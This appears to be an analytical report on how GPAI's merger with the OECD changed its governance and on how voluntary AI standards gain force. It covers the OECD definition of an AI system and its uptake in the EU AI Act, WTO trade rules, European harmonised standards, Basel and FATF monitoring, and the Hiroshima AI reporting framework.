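|---|---|---|
| Who writes reports | Expert project leads and their working group | The secretariat, in consultation with experts |
| Who approves reports | The project leads | Governments, in the Plenary |
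| How governments decide | By a two-thirds vote if anyone objects | By consensus |
| Experts' voting power | Half the seats on the Steering Committee | None |
| Who funds the secretariat | Members, in equal voluntary shares | Mainly the OECD's core budget, with fees from members that do not pay into it |

Experts lost the most formal power. They still advise, propose projects and sit on the new Steering Group, but that group makes no decisions, and they are only observers in the Plenary. GPAI's experts and the OECD's own AI network merged into a single community, made up mostly of member governments' nominees. The secretariat prepares a report's outline with the experts, shows it to the Steering Group and then takes it to the Plenary. Governments can therefore object before the secretariat writes the full report, which returns to the Plenary for approval.

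In exchange, the experts' work can now carry governments' approval. For example, the Plenary can approve a guide to testing recruitment software and publish it with the logos of both GPAI and the OECD. A labour ministry that wanted to use the guide could then point out that every member had agreed to it.

Experts can work more freely under a separate "affiliated" brand. Members have three weeks to comment on each of these projects when it is proposed, and GPAI's budget does not pay for them. The UK's partnership with CEIMIA used the brand of the expert community's centres, which suggests that something like the old GPAI still exists alongside the new one.

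The concept note also promises that members will take part on an "equal footing", whether or not they belong to the OECD. India and Senegal have the same say in the Plenary as France or the United States, and GPAI planned to let their nationals apply for jobs in the secretariat. This mattered to the countries outside the OECD, which might otherwise have had a lower status than OECD members. Their fee also fell from €54,000 to €20,000.

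But funding still gives the OECD's members a stronger position. The eight members now outside the OECD pay about €160,000 a year in fees, so most of the secretariat's funding must come from elsewhere. GPAI approves its own budget, which then becomes part of the OECD's overall budget, and it works under the OECD's rules of procedure. Members outside the OECD have an equal vote on how GPAI spends its money, but not on how much the OECD makes available.

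### Guidance, frameworks and the need for consensus

Under the concept note, the Plenary can "review, comment, approve and declassify" the partnership's work, which includes policy analysis, reports, and "guidance documents and frameworks". Declassifying a document here means releasing it for publication.

This is a broader role than governments had under the 2022 Terms. The concept note neither repeats nor expressly repeals the clause that steered GPAI away from high-level norms and policy, so a cautious member could still argue that GPAI should avoid writing new principles. But it would be hard to argue that GPAI must stay out of policy altogether, since the Plenary's first listed task is to discuss AI governance and policy. Michael Kratsios had assured the public in 2020 that GPAI would not be a policy-making body, but in their Belgrade declaration, the ministers of GPAI (2024) credited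 GPAI and the OECD with leadership in "developing international, evidence-based and consensus-based AI policy".

Nine days after the Belgrade declaration, GPAI used the Plenary's new role to approve a common 29-field format for reporting AI incidents. Experts could have designed the same format under the old rules, but the European Commission would have had less reason to align its guidance with a format that no government had approved.

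The broader mandate came with a stricter decision rule. Previously, ministers could have issued a recommendation even if a third of members objected. The Plenary needs consensus, so any of GPAI's 46 countries can hold up a document. This makes the Plenary's approval more valuable, because no government can later say that it was outvoted. It also favours texts that no government strongly objects to, such as a voluntary reporting form. A framework for when developers should stop training a dangerous model would be much harder to agree on.

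Consensus may also have made it harder for GPAI to expel a member. Two-thirds of ministers could previously expel a country, but the concept note contains no similar procedure. Unless the old one survives, a government facing expulsion could presumably block the decision.

### What GPAI still cannot adopt

GPAI cannot adopt an OECD legal instrument, such as a new Recommendation on AI. That power belongs to the OECD Council, which is separate from GPAI's own Council of ministers. The OECD Council is the OECD's main decision-making body and consists of ambassadors from member countries and the European Commission, according to the terms of reference for the OECD's expert network (OECD, 2024). Brazil, India and Singapore sit on GPAI's Council but not on the OECD's.

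The concept note gives GPAI no part in adopting legal instruments. GPAI can do preparatory work for them, and Brookings expects the merger to create a direct channel through which GPAI's work can "contribute to OECD soft law development". India, which is not an OECD member, has equal footing inside GPAI but not in the OECD Council. It could therefore help write a GPAI framework and have no vote on the final text if the OECD turned parts of it into a Recommendation. It could accept the Recommendation afterwards, as other non-members have done with the AI Principles.

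This restriction still leaves GPAI some room to set policy standards. The concept note envisages that GPAI's Council will adopt a statement or declaration each year, and it does not prevent ministers from using one to say what governments or companies should do. Such a declaration would in substance be a policy standard, but it would lack the status of an OECD instrument and the formal process by which countries sign up to one.

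### GPAI in 2026

GPAI has made little use of this room so far. The Belgrade declaration of December 2024 mostly commits members to further analysis and "development of best practices" on subjects such as employment, data protection and biotechnology. Ministers planned to meet next in Bratislava, but as of mid-2026 the OECD's *GPAI Declarations*, a list that starts with the Tokyo meeting of 2022, included no declaration later than Belgrade's.

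GPAI's Council met in New Delhi on 20 February 2026, on the margins of India's AI Impact Summit, with ministers from Singapore and South Korea as chairs. The meeting produced a co-chairs' summary, which mainly records what governments discussed, rather than a declaration, in which they jointly commit to a text. The Council therefore adopted no new commitments in the form that the concept note had envisaged. This does not prove that members disagreed, since the summit may have taken up most of the diplomats' time. Digital Today, a Korean news outlet, called GPAI a "consultative body" in its account, which is a fair description of the meeting.

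The work programme in GPAI's summary is also mostly about information. Ministers asked for broader tracking of national AI policies, live data on computing capacity and investment, and more analysis of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with some independence). They also wanted to add open-source tools to the OECD's catalogue of resources for trustworthy AI and to examine how AI affects agriculture. The three expert centres reported on pilot projects, competitions and work with young people. On 11 June 2026, according to Project Liberty Institute (2026), the OECD and GPAI invited the institute to present its work with investors on responsible AI.

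Two projects that ministers discussed in New Delhi come closer to setting standards. One is to widen participation in the reporting framework for the Hiroshima AI Process, a G7 initiative with a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers. The other is an "AI Policy Toolkit", which GPAI plans to develop with non-member countries. The toolkit would only be advice, but governments with few AI specialists may well copy policies from it.

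## How a non-binding text becomes law or a trade rule

GPAI's documents are not binding, and neither are most of the OECD's. White & Case, a law firm, points out that AI principles from the OECD, the UN and the G7 "impose no legal obligations on businesses". But a voluntary text can gain legal effect even if the body that wrote it has no power to impose it. Legislators can copy it into a statute, a trade treaty can oblige governments to base their own rules on it, and a law can treat a company's adherence to it as evidence of compliance.

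### How the OECD makes a standard

Article 5 of the OECD's founding Convention allows the organisation to take decisions, make recommendations to its members, and enter into agreements with countries and other international organisations. A Decision binds every member except those that abstain when the Council adopts it. A Recommendation has no legal force, but notes to the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) describe Recommendations as a political commitment, with an expectation that adherents "will do their best to implement them". Since 1961, OECD members have developed about 460 substantive legal instruments of all kinds.

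Article 6 of the OECD Convention sets the same voting rule for Decisions and Recommendations. Every member must agree or abstain, and the measure does not apply to those that abstain. The voting rule therefore did not prevent members from adopting a binding Decision on AI in 2019, but they chose a Recommendation, which committed them to less.

The OECD took about a year to draft its Recommendation on AI. In May 2018 its committee on digital policy agreed to form an expert group of more than 50 members from governments, companies, universities, trade unions and civil society. The group met four times between September 2018 and February 2019. The committee used the group's final paper to write a draft Recommendation, consulted other OECD bodies and approved the draft at a special meeting in mid-March 2019. Ministers adopted it in the OECD Council that May. GPAI had no such committee stage before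 2024.

The Recommendation uses a different verb for each audience. The Council "recommends" that adherents promote and implement five principles, such as transparency and accountability, and follow five further recommendations in their national policies. It "calls on" everyone who develops or operates AI systems to apply the principles too, and "invites" other countries to adhere. It "instructs" only its own committee, which must report on how countries are implementing the text.

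Countries outside the OECD can adhere, but they don't get a vote on later changes. The OECD counts 47 adherents on its overview page, the same total as in May 2024 (OECD, 2024). These are the 38 OECD members, the EU and eight other countries: Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Malta, Peru, Romania, Singapore and Ukraine. The total is probably out of date, because Saudi Arabia adhered in June 2025, according to the Saudi Gazette's *In a boost with global standard, Saudi Arabia joins OECD Recommendation* (2025), which would make 48. India, a founding member of GPAI, was not among the eight.

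In June 2019, G20 leaders, including those of China and India, which had not adhered to the Recommendation, also welcomed a set of AI principles drawn from it.

### What the 2024 revision changed

Ministers revised the OECD Recommendation on 3 May 2024, mainly because of generative AI. They added misinformation, environmental sustainability and deliberate misuse to the subjects it covers. Under a new safety clause, there should be mechanisms to override, repair or safely shut down systems that risk causing undue harm or "exhibit undesired behaviour". The 2019 text was less specific, though it included the principle that systems should work safely under foreseeable misuse.

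At least one change made the text less demanding. Under the 2019 transparency principle, AI developers and operators were to provide information that would enable people to understand an outcome that affected them. Under the 2024 version, they are to give a plain explanation of the data and logic behind an output only "where feasible and useful". The qualification may just be realistic, because the output of a large language model is much harder to explain than a credit score, but it also gives companies an easy reason not to explain.

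The revision also loosened the reporting timetable. The original text required a first report within five years and others "regularly thereafter". The committee must now report by May 2029 and at least once every ten years after that.

In the first of these reports, the OECD (2024) concluded that adherents were implementing the Recommendation. It found that 41 of them had a national AI strategy, whereas only a few countries had one in 2017, and that the principles of Israel and the UK reflected the OECD's. Korea, Italy, Lithuania and Türkiye told the OECD that their strategies drew on its text. This is fairly weak evidence of influence, because much of it came from the governments themselves, and many of them would presumably have written an AI strategy anyway that covered skills and research funding. Shared wording between two documents is better evidence, and the OECD's definition of an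 AI system can be traced phrase by phrase.

### One definition in four texts

The definition matters because a law on AI applies only to what counts as AI. The OECD's 2019 version described a machine-based system that could "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions" for human-defined objectives. This suited software that scored loan applications but fit chatbots less well. A poem is not obviously a prediction, recommendation or decision, and nobody specifies a separate objective for each thing a chatbot learns to do.

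The OECD Council adopted a new version of its definition of an AI system on 8 November 2023. Much the same definition later appeared in Article 3(1) of the EU's AI Act and Article 2 of the AI convention of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU. The OECD reported that both had "adopted the updated OECD definition". The convention follows that definition almost exactly, but the AI Act follows it less closely.

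| Element | OECD, 2019 | OECD, 2023 | EU AI Act | Council of Europe convention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of system | "machine-based" | Same | Same | Same |
| Objectives | "human-defined" | "explicit or implicit" | As OECD 2023 | As OECD 2023 |
| How it works | Not specified | "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" | As OECD 2023 | As OECD 2023 |
| Outputs | Predictions, recommendations, decisions | Adds "content" | As OECD 2023 | As OECD 2023 |
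| Effect | "influencing real or virtual environments" | "can influence physical or virtual environments" | As OECD 2023 | "may influence" |
| Autonomy | "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" | Systems "vary in their levels of autonomy" | As OECD 2019 | As OECD 2023 |
| Adaptiveness after deployment | Not mentioned | Systems vary in it | A system "may exhibit" it | As OECD 2023 |

The EU's main change is in the last two rows. The OECD put autonomy in a separate sentence about how AI systems differ. The EU moved it into the definition itself, using a phrase from 2019 that the OECD had just dropped, so a system must have some autonomy to fall under the Act. In its February 2025 guidelines, which are also non-binding, the European Commission interprets this as some independence from human involvement. It treats adaptiveness as optional because the Act says only that a system "may"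 have it.

The most important word in practice is "infers", which also appears in a voluntary text and helps decide which suppliers must meet the Act's strict requirements. One employer might sort job applications with software that applies a manager's rule, such as rejecting anyone without a driving licence. Recital 12 of the Act excludes systems that only carry out rules defined by people, so the Act would not cover that software. Another employer might use software that has learned from past hiring decisions which applicants to prefer. This software infers how to rank people from the data it receives, so it would not fall under that exclusion, and recruitment is one of the Act's high-risk uses.

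However, the OECD may not have written these phrases first. The Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act used the OECD's 2019 wording on "human-defined objectives", but it also listed "content" among the outputs, more than two years before the OECD did. The negotiating text that EU governments agreed in December 2022 described a system that "infers" how to achieve its objectives. The European Parliament's June 2023 version included "explicit or implicit objectives" and "physical or virtual environments". Most of what the OECD added in November 2023 had therefore already appeared in EU drafts.

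The OECD gives "alignment with other international processes" as one reason for replacing "real" with "physical", and says that its members saw a "window of opportunity" in 2023. EU negotiators reached a political deal on the AI Act in December, a month after the OECD revised its definition. Publication dates can't show who borrowed from whom, because 22 of the EU's 27 countries belong to the OECD and their officials could have carried wording between the two negotiations. Most likely, the negotiations converged. The OECD's own contribution was getting the United States, Japan and other non-EU countries to agree on a definition that the EU could also accept.

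A law that copies a definition also doesn't change when the original does. If the OECD revises its definition again, companies in Europe will have to follow the older wording in Article 3(1) until the EU's legislators amend it.

### How trade law gives standards force

Trade law can put pressure on governments to use international standards they have not chosen to copy. Article 2.4 of the WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade requires members to use relevant international standards, including those that are nearly complete, "as a basis for" mandatory product rules. Members need not use a standard that would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim, for example because of their climate.

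Under Article 2.5, WTO judges presume that a government's rule is not an unnecessary obstacle to trade if it serves one of certain listed purposes, including health, safety and national security, and is in accordance with a relevant international standard. A country that challenges the rule can still try to prove otherwise.

Peru's dispute with Europe over tinned sardines showed how much a voluntary standard can matter in trade. A 1989 European regulation allowed only one species, *Sardina pilchardus*, to be sold as "preserved sardines", but Peru exported a Pacific species, *Sardinops sagax*. The Codex Alimentarius Commission, a food standards body run by two UN agencies, had a voluntary standard that let sellers call other species sardines if they added a qualifying name, such as "Pacific sardines". Peru argued that Europe should have based its rule on this standard.

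In *EC–Sardines* (2002), the WTO's Appellate Body agreed with Peru that a rule cannot be "based on" a standard it contradicts, and that Article 2.4 also covers rules made before the treaty took effect. Europe objected that nobody had shown that Codex members adopted their standard by consensus, but the Appellate Body held that the treaty did not require consensus. It ruled in Europe's favour that Peru had to prove the standard effective and appropriate, but found that Peru had done so. In 2003, the EU amended its regulation to let other species carry the name "sardines" alongside their scientific names.

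The Codex standard remained voluntary after the ruling, but the EU had to change a binding law because it conflicted with the standard. The EU would have had to do so even if its delegates had opposed the standard from the start.

This route has weakened since then. The Appellate Body lost its quorum in December 2019, so a government that loses a case can now often stall it by filing an appeal that no one can hear. Some WTO members, including the EU, have agreed to use arbitration among themselves instead, but the United States has not. The presumption in Article 2.5 still has some value outside formal disputes, because trade officials in Geneva use the treaty's terms when they question one another's draft rules.

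### Whether GPAI guidance would qualify

The treaty names no standard-setting bodies, but in 2000 the WTO committee responsible for it agreed on six principles for developing international standards: transparency, openness, impartiality and consensus, effectiveness and relevance, coherence, and attention to the needs of developing countries. Openness is the difficult principle for GPAI, because membership of a standard-setting body should be open, without discrimination, to the relevant bodies of at least all the WTO's more than 160 members.

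Suppose GPAI's Plenary approved a guide to testing the AI in hospital scanners, and Brazil made the tests compulsory for every scanner sold there. The treaty would apply because a scanner is a product. The guide would probably meet the treaty's definition of a standard, since it would set out voluntary tests for repeated use. If China complained on behalf of its manufacturers, Brazil would want to claim the presumption in Article 2.5. To do so, it would have to show that the guide was an international standard.

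A Chinese application to join GPAI would probably fail, because GPAI admits a country only if every existing member consents. According to the OECD, an applicant must also accept the OECD's Recommendation, show that it is promoting responsible AI "grounded in human rights" and be able to nominate experts with enough knowledge of AI. GPAI publishes these conditions, accepts applications at any time and encourages new countries to apply, but any one member could keep China out without having to show that China had failed to meet a condition.

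The Appellate Body faced a very similar question in *US–Tuna II* (2012). Mexico wanted the United States to base its "dolphin-safe" label for tinned tuna on a definition from an international dolphin conservation agreement. Other countries could join the agreement only if its existing parties agreed by consensus to invite them. Mexico called the invitation a formality. The judges disagreed and found that the agreement was not open to every WTO member, so its definition was not an international standard. GPAI's consensus rule would be hard to distinguish from the dolphin agreement's, and its test of shared values gives existing members a further reason to refuse applicants.

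It also mattered in the same ruling whether other countries recognised the body's activities in standardisation. GPAI's old description of itself could seriously weaken Brazil's case on this point. China's lawyers could quote the American assurance of 2020 and the clause on norms in the 2022 Terms. Brazil could point to the Plenary's broader role since 2024, but it would have to explain why a partnership that had avoided the label of standard-setter for years now deserved it.

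Without the presumption, Brazil's rule could still be legal, but it would have to meet the ordinary requirement that a rule restrict trade no more than necessary for its purpose. GPAI's technical work might help Brazil show that it does. By the same reasoning, GPAI's other members couldn't use Article 2.4 to complain if Brazil ignored the guide and wrote its own tests.

Much AI is also not a product in this sense. A company that offers a chatbot over the internet is probably supplying a service, which falls under a separate WTO agreement with weaker rules on standards. That agreement also gives weight to the standards of international organisations, but a footnote limits these to organisations open to at least all WTO members, so GPAI would face the same obstacle.

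GPAI's members could avoid the problem by taking the guide to ISO. A national standards body, such as Brazil's or Japan's, could propose the guide's contents as a new project. If ISO's members approved the result, the tests would have a much better claim to be an international standard, but GPAI would lose control of the wording.

### ISO/IEC 42001 and its European counterpart

The project would probably go to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, the subcommittee on AI that ISO and the IEC set up in 2017. ANSI, the American standards organisation, runs its secretariat. China is a full member, which it cannot be in GPAI. A draft becomes an international standard if two-thirds of the participating national bodies vote for it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against, so no single country can block it.

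The subcommittee's best-known standard is ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routine checks through which an organisation controls its use of AI. For example, a company must assess the risks of its AI systems, audit its own procedures and correct any faults it finds. It can then pay an outside auditor to certify that it has done so. The certificate covers how the company manages its use of AI, not whether a particular model is safe.

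The AI Act gives legal weight to a narrower group of documents, called harmonised standards. Under Article 40, high-risk AI systems and general-purpose models that conform to a harmonised standard receive a "presumption of conformity": authorities must presume that they meet the legal requirements the standard covers. Europe's recognised standards organisations, in this case mainly CEN and CENELEC, write harmonised standards only at the Commission's request. The Commission then reviews each standard and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, records the Commission's account of these steps.

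Once the high-risk rules apply, Article 17 of the Act will require the supplier of the recruitment software that learned from past hiring decisions to have a quality management system. The supplier may design its own, but it must then persuade a regulator that the design is good enough. If it follows the harmonised standard instead, the regulator must find a reason to reject the system. The standard remains voluntary in law, but ignoring it would be risky for a small company with no compliance department.

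For some systems, the standard also affects who can assess compliance. Under Article 43 of the EU AI Act, the supplier of a high-risk biometric system can assess its own product if it has applied harmonised standards in full. Otherwise, it needs an outside assessor.

ISO/IEC 42001 does not give this benefit. The "EN" in the title of its British edition, BS EN ISO/IEC 42001, shows that Europe's standards organisations have adopted it, but adoption is not enough without a reference in the Official Journal. For Article 17, CEN and CENELEC instead wrote a new document, EN 18286, which Adam Leon Smith called "a home-grown European Standard" in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. ISO/IEC 42001 helps an organisation manage AI in line with its own objectives, while EN 18286 is about meeting the obligations of one European law. According to *What is this standard BS EN 18286:2026*, a guide from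 BSI, the UK's national standards body, companies that have already adopted ISO/IEC 42001 need not start again, because they can use EN 18286 with a mapping between the Act's obligations and their existing system.

### The state of the European standards in late 2026

EN 18286, which covers quality management, is so far the only harmonised standard for the AI Act. It had been published by the end of July 2026, when CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced it as the first standard in support of the Act. It took legal effect on 14 October, when the Commission published its reference, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The European Parliament research service's *AI Act – Implementation timeline* (2026) reported that the other standards for high-risk systems were still in development in October.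 A company that follows EN 18286 can therefore be presumed to have adequate quality management, but it cannot yet get the same presumption for its training data, human oversight or accuracy.

The work is well behind schedule. In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to deliver the standards by April 2025. They missed that date, and the Commission updated its request in June 2025. The Parliament's research service gives the new deadline as August 2025, but a presentation published by the Council of the EU gives August 2026, which is more plausible for an extension granted in June 2025. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an "exceptional package of measures", adopted in October 2025 and intended to have the standards ready by the end of 2026. As part of the package, the two organisations asked for a small drafting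 group to finish six of the most delayed texts.

For general-purpose models, which include the most capable systems, the Commission had not even requested standards by October 2026. It points developers to the EU's code of practice as a comparable tool for compliance. But the Parliament's research service notes that only harmonised standards can provide the presumption of conformity. A developer that follows the code has useful evidence to show the Commission, but the Commission doesn't have to presume that the developer has complied.

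EU judges have started to treat harmonised standards partly as law because the standards affect legal duties. In March 2024, in a case brought by two campaigning organisations, the Court of Justice found an overriding public interest in disclosing them. The European Commission (2024) cited the ruling a few months later in a decision on a standard for sterile medical products. Standards organisations usually sell their documents to fund their work, which is reasonable when the documents are only technical advice but harder to defend when citizens need to read them to find out what the law requires.

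Who takes part in the drafting has also become a public issue. The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission how it reviewed the development of AI standards and how transparent and inclusive the process was. On 27 November 2026, she called on the Commission to make improvements (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Some outsiders do take part. ANEC, which represents consumers in standards work, contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), and a special task group works on inclusiveness. But the small group set up in 2025 to speed up the late drafts consisted of experts who were already active, which probably made it harder for newcomers to influence the texts.

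### Whether uptake gives the drafters power

A sceptic could say that none of this gives the OECD any power, let alone GPAI. Legislators decide whether to borrow a text, and they can write their own or change what they borrow, as the EU did when it moved autonomy into the definition of an AI system. On this view, a body whose text becomes law is useful to lawmakers in the way a dictionary is useful to a judge, but it does not make law itself.

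A common argument is that whoever writes the default text influences the rules that follow. An agreed definition saves negotiators from reopening the question, and anyone who wants to depart from it has to explain why. The EU's AI Act gives some support to this. The Commission's 2021 proposal tied the definition of AI to a list of techniques in an annex, including machine learning and statistical methods. The final Act drops the list and follows the structure of the OECD's definition, though the EU was not bound to do so. Under Recital 12, the definition should be closely aligned with the work of international organisations, partly to win wide acceptance.

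However, the history of the definition makes it hard to say whose power this was. Many of the phrases had already appeared in EU drafts, and EU governments helped to approve the OECD's version, so to that extent they were accepting a text they had influenced. OECD members outside the EU gained more. The United States has no vote on EU legislation, but it had a say in the OECD's definition, most of which is now EU law. India had no vote in either place. The choice of forum thus affected who could shape the law, even though the forum had no authority over the outcome. American officials had worried about much the same possibility with GPAI in 2020, but here it worked to their advantage.

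The sceptic's argument is also much weaker where legislators commit themselves before the text exists. The EU's legislators could read the OECD's definition before they voted on the AI Act. But they also promised a presumption of conformity to companies that followed whatever standard the Commission accepted, and EN 18286 came out two years after the Act. WTO members made an even broader commitment in the 1990s, when they agreed to base their product rules on international standards that others would write later. The Commission can still refuse to publish a reference to a bad standard, and a WTO member can argue that a standard is inappropriate, but the drafters' text stands unless somebody finds a good reason to reject it.

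Nobody has made such a promise about GPAI's work. If the Commission uses the partnership's incident-reporting fields in its own forms, it will have read them first and can drop any it doesn't like.

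## How monitoring gives voluntary standards force

Two financial bodies have had far more success than GPAI with rules that have no legal force of their own. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision sets out how much capital banks should hold, and the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets out how countries should fight money laundering and the financing of terrorism. Most countries have put at least part of both sets of rules into national law. Neither body can force them to, but both check what governments have done and publish the results.

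### The Basel Committee

The Basel Committee's charter gives it no "formal supranational authority" and states that its decisions "do not have legal force". The Committee relies instead on its members' promises in the charter to apply its standards at home by a set deadline and to let other members review how they have done so. *International organizations*, a page by Poland's financial supervisor, KNF, lists 45 members from 28 jurisdictions, all central banks or banking supervisors.

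This membership explains much of the Committee's influence, because the officials who negotiate a standard often write or enforce the matching rule at home. Under Basel III, the package that followed the 2008 financial crisis, a bank needs common equity (mostly shareholders' money) worth at least 4.5% of its risk-weighted assets. A German bank has to comply because an EU regulation contains the same figure. If it falls short, it answers to its supervisor, not to the Committee.

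The Basel Committee began assessing its members' rules in 2012. A team of supervisors from other countries compares each member's rules with the Basel text, estimates how much each gap matters and awards one of four grades, which the Committee publishes. Several members got a better grade by correcting their rules while the assessment was still under way.

Publicity had less effect on the EU. In December 2014 the Committee graded the United States' capital rules "largely compliant" but the EU's "materially non-compliant", the second-lowest grade. One reason was that the EU had exempted many of banks' derivatives contracts with ordinary companies from a capital charge. The EU kept the exemption when it revised its rules ten years later. The grade was embarrassing, but no one penalized the EU or its banks.

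### How the FATF evaluates a country

The G7 created the FATF in 1989, together with the European Commission and eight other countries. Its standard is a set of 40 Recommendations that require, for example, that banks verify their customers' identities and report suspicious transactions. Through a network of regional bodies, more than 200 jurisdictions have promised to follow them, including many that did not help write them.

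Every few years each country goes through a "mutual evaluation". The assessors include legal and financial experts from other countries, FATF staff and officials from organisations such as the International Monetary Fund (IMF), according to White & Case's *The Economic Impact of FATF Grey-Listing*. They first review the country's laws and rate it on each Recommendation as compliant, largely compliant, partially compliant or non-compliant. They then visit the country and rate how well its system works in practice, from high to low, on each of 11 outcomes. A country that requires banks to report suspicious transactions could therefore get good ratings for its laws but poor ones for its results if its police never open the reports.

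Member governments discuss the draft, and the FATF publishes the final report with all the ratings. Poor ratings lead to a closer review. In the fourth round of evaluations, for example, a rating of partially compliant or worse on at least 20 of the 40 Recommendations triggered one. The country then normally had a year to improve before the FATF decided whether to list it.

The FATF keeps two lists, which it updates three times a year. Countries on the grey list have agreed to fix specific weaknesses by set dates, and the FATF monitors their progress, according to its *grey list* (2026). The blacklist is for countries that are not cooperating, and the FATF asks other governments to impose extra checks and countermeasures on them. In June 2026 it added Bosnia and Herzegovina and Iraq to the grey list and removed Algeria and Namibia, according to the New Zealand Department of Internal Affairs'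 *Jurisdictions under increased monitoring* (2026).

A fifth round of evaluations began in late 2025 and will last nearly six years. It gives more weight to results in practice, which are harder for a government to improve than its laws.

### How a warning reaches a bank

The FATF does not ask banks to treat customers from grey-listed countries differently, but national regulators pass the list on to the firms they supervise. In June 2026 the Securities Commission of The Bahamas encouraged firms to consider the list when they assess the risk of a customer or transaction, while noting that the FATF itself was not calling for enhanced checks (*Financial Action Task Force Public Statement*, 2026).

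Suppose a small bank in a newly listed country needs its account at a large New York bank to send and receive dollars. The New York bank may earn little from this account and already pays staff to check the payments. After the listing, it has to ask more questions about each payment, and it may decide that closing the account is cheaper, which economists call "de-risking". The small bank's customers then wait longer and pay more to receive money from abroad, even if none of them has done anything wrong.

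According to a Lawfare review of the political scientist Julia Morse's book on the FATF, the organisation has no tool of its own for punishing financial firms and came to rely on banks to enforce its standards. Banks enforce these voluntary standards because binding national laws against money laundering carry heavy penalties. In 2012, for example, HSBC agreed to pay US authorities about $1.9 billion over failures in its controls. Banks can use the FATF's list to see where they are most likely to incur such penalties.

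### How much a listing costs

*The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021), an IMF working paper, estimated how gray-listing affects the money entering a country, using data on 89 mostly emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017. Countries with weak controls may attract less foreign money for many other reasons, such as slow growth or a poor credit rating, so the paper used lasso, a machine-learning technique that picks the most useful explanations from a long list and drops the rest. It then estimated the effect of listing with those other factors held constant.

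Kida and Paetzold found that inflows fell by an average of 7.6% of GDP when a country joined the grey list. Direct investment and purchases of shares and bonds each fell by about 3% of GDP, and other flows, such as bank loans, by 3.6%. These percentages are of quarterly GDP, so the falls are smaller than they may look. In a country with an annual GDP of $100 billion, a fall of 7.6% would be about $1.9 billion in a quarter. Inflows recovered after the initial drop, and Kida and Paetzold suggest the drop may have been an overreaction by investors who did not yet know how others would respond.

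*Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026), a more recent working paper from the Inter-American Development Bank, gives a much lower estimate of the fall: between 1.3% and 2.6% of quarterly GDP, or $325 million to $650 million in the same country. It also finds a sudden drop of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points on the date the FATF published its decision. Banks often see a listing coming and adjust early, so a drop at publication is more likely to come from the listing itself. When countries left the list, only 40% to 70% of the lost inflows returned, probably because a bank that has closed an account is slow to open a new one.

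Other researchers have found that listing has little or no effect. Kida and Paetzold describe a study of 38 tax havens that found little systematic effect, and another of 126 countries that found no consistent effect on banks' foreign claims as a whole. *FATF blacklists don't work the way you think they do* (Case-Ruchala and Nance, 2020) most directly challenges the claim that markets punish listed countries. Case-Ruchala and Nance repeated the statistical analysis behind that claim, and their later work found no correlation between listing and financial harm on four measures of financial flows. Lagarda and Verastegui accept that the results depend on which countries a study includes and how it defines a listing.

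The evidence on payments may be the most persuasive, because it measures what banks do more directly. A study that Kida and Paetzold cite used records from SWIFT, the messaging network through which banks arrange international transfers. It found that the number of payments sent to a country from abroad fell by 7% to 10% after the country was listed. A listing probably does some financial damage, but the amount varies a lot and is likely to be smaller than the IMF paper's headline figure. The threat can still work if finance ministers believe the higher estimates, because a government that changes its laws to avoid the list never finds out how much damage listing would have done.

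Countries may also change their laws without reducing crime. Lagarda and Verastegui note that their results do not show that grey-listing reduces money laundering, and they cite research suggesting that it can trap developing countries in cycles of superficial compliance. More than a third of the UN's least developed countries have been on the list at some point, according to IFC Review's *A united front*. Since June 2024 the FATF has prioritized richer countries when choosing which to review for listing.

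### What the financial bodies had in common

Both bodies wrote standards specific enough for an outsider to check, assessed countries regularly, and published the results. Banks could also make a bad FATF result expensive for the country concerned. Without that financial pressure, a large economy could accept a poor grade, as the EU did. The pressure would have been less effective without checkable standards, because a government that cannot tell why it is on a list does not know how to get off it.

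Both systems also depend on national law. Basel standards apply to banks through national rules, and banks worry about the FATF's list because they can be fined for handling criminal money, so neither system is proof that voluntary standards work without regulation.

This system took time to build. The FATF issued its first Recommendations in 1990 and did not publish a blacklist until 2000.

### The Hiroshima code of conduct

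The closest equivalent in AI began with the G7 summit in Hiroshima in May 2023. Later that year the G7 agreed a voluntary code of conduct for organisations developing advanced AI systems. It lists 11 actions, such as identifying and reducing risks, reporting publicly on what systems can and cannot do, and helping people recognise AI-generated content. In 2024 the G7 asked the OECD for "appropriate mechanisms to monitor the voluntary application" of the code, according to the G7's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process* (2024). The OECD launched the resulting reporting framework in February 2025.

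*The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) lists the 39 questions in the first version of the framework, which were mostly open-ended and grouped under seven themes. Organisations had to explain, for instance, how they assess risks, handle security problems and incidents, tell users that they are dealing with AI, and invest in safety research. There was no page limit, and each organisation could describe either a particular model or its practices as a whole.

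Version 2.0 followed on 28 May 2026. It combines written answers with tick-boxes, which make it possible to count answers. It also asks about AI agents and has different questions for companies that develop models, build applications or use AI systems. In *Governing agentic AI*, published on 1 December 2026, OECD staff reported that 26 of the 31 organisations that had responded by September build or use agents. Twenty of the 26 described specific ways of identifying the risks from agents, but only eight described assessing the whole system around an agent, including the tools and data it can reach.

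These figures are useful, and nobody could have produced them from the first version's essays, but they are counts of what companies wrote about themselves. The code's first action is for developers to take "appropriate measures" to identify and reduce risks, but there is no threshold like Basel's 4.5% for deciding which measures are appropriate.

### Who has reported

By the end of November 2026 the OECD's public register held 60 reports, 25 from 2025 and 35 from 2026. They came from 44 organisations, 16 of which reported in both years. The participants include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, many Japanese and French companies, the Paris transport operator RATP and a preparatory school in Korea.

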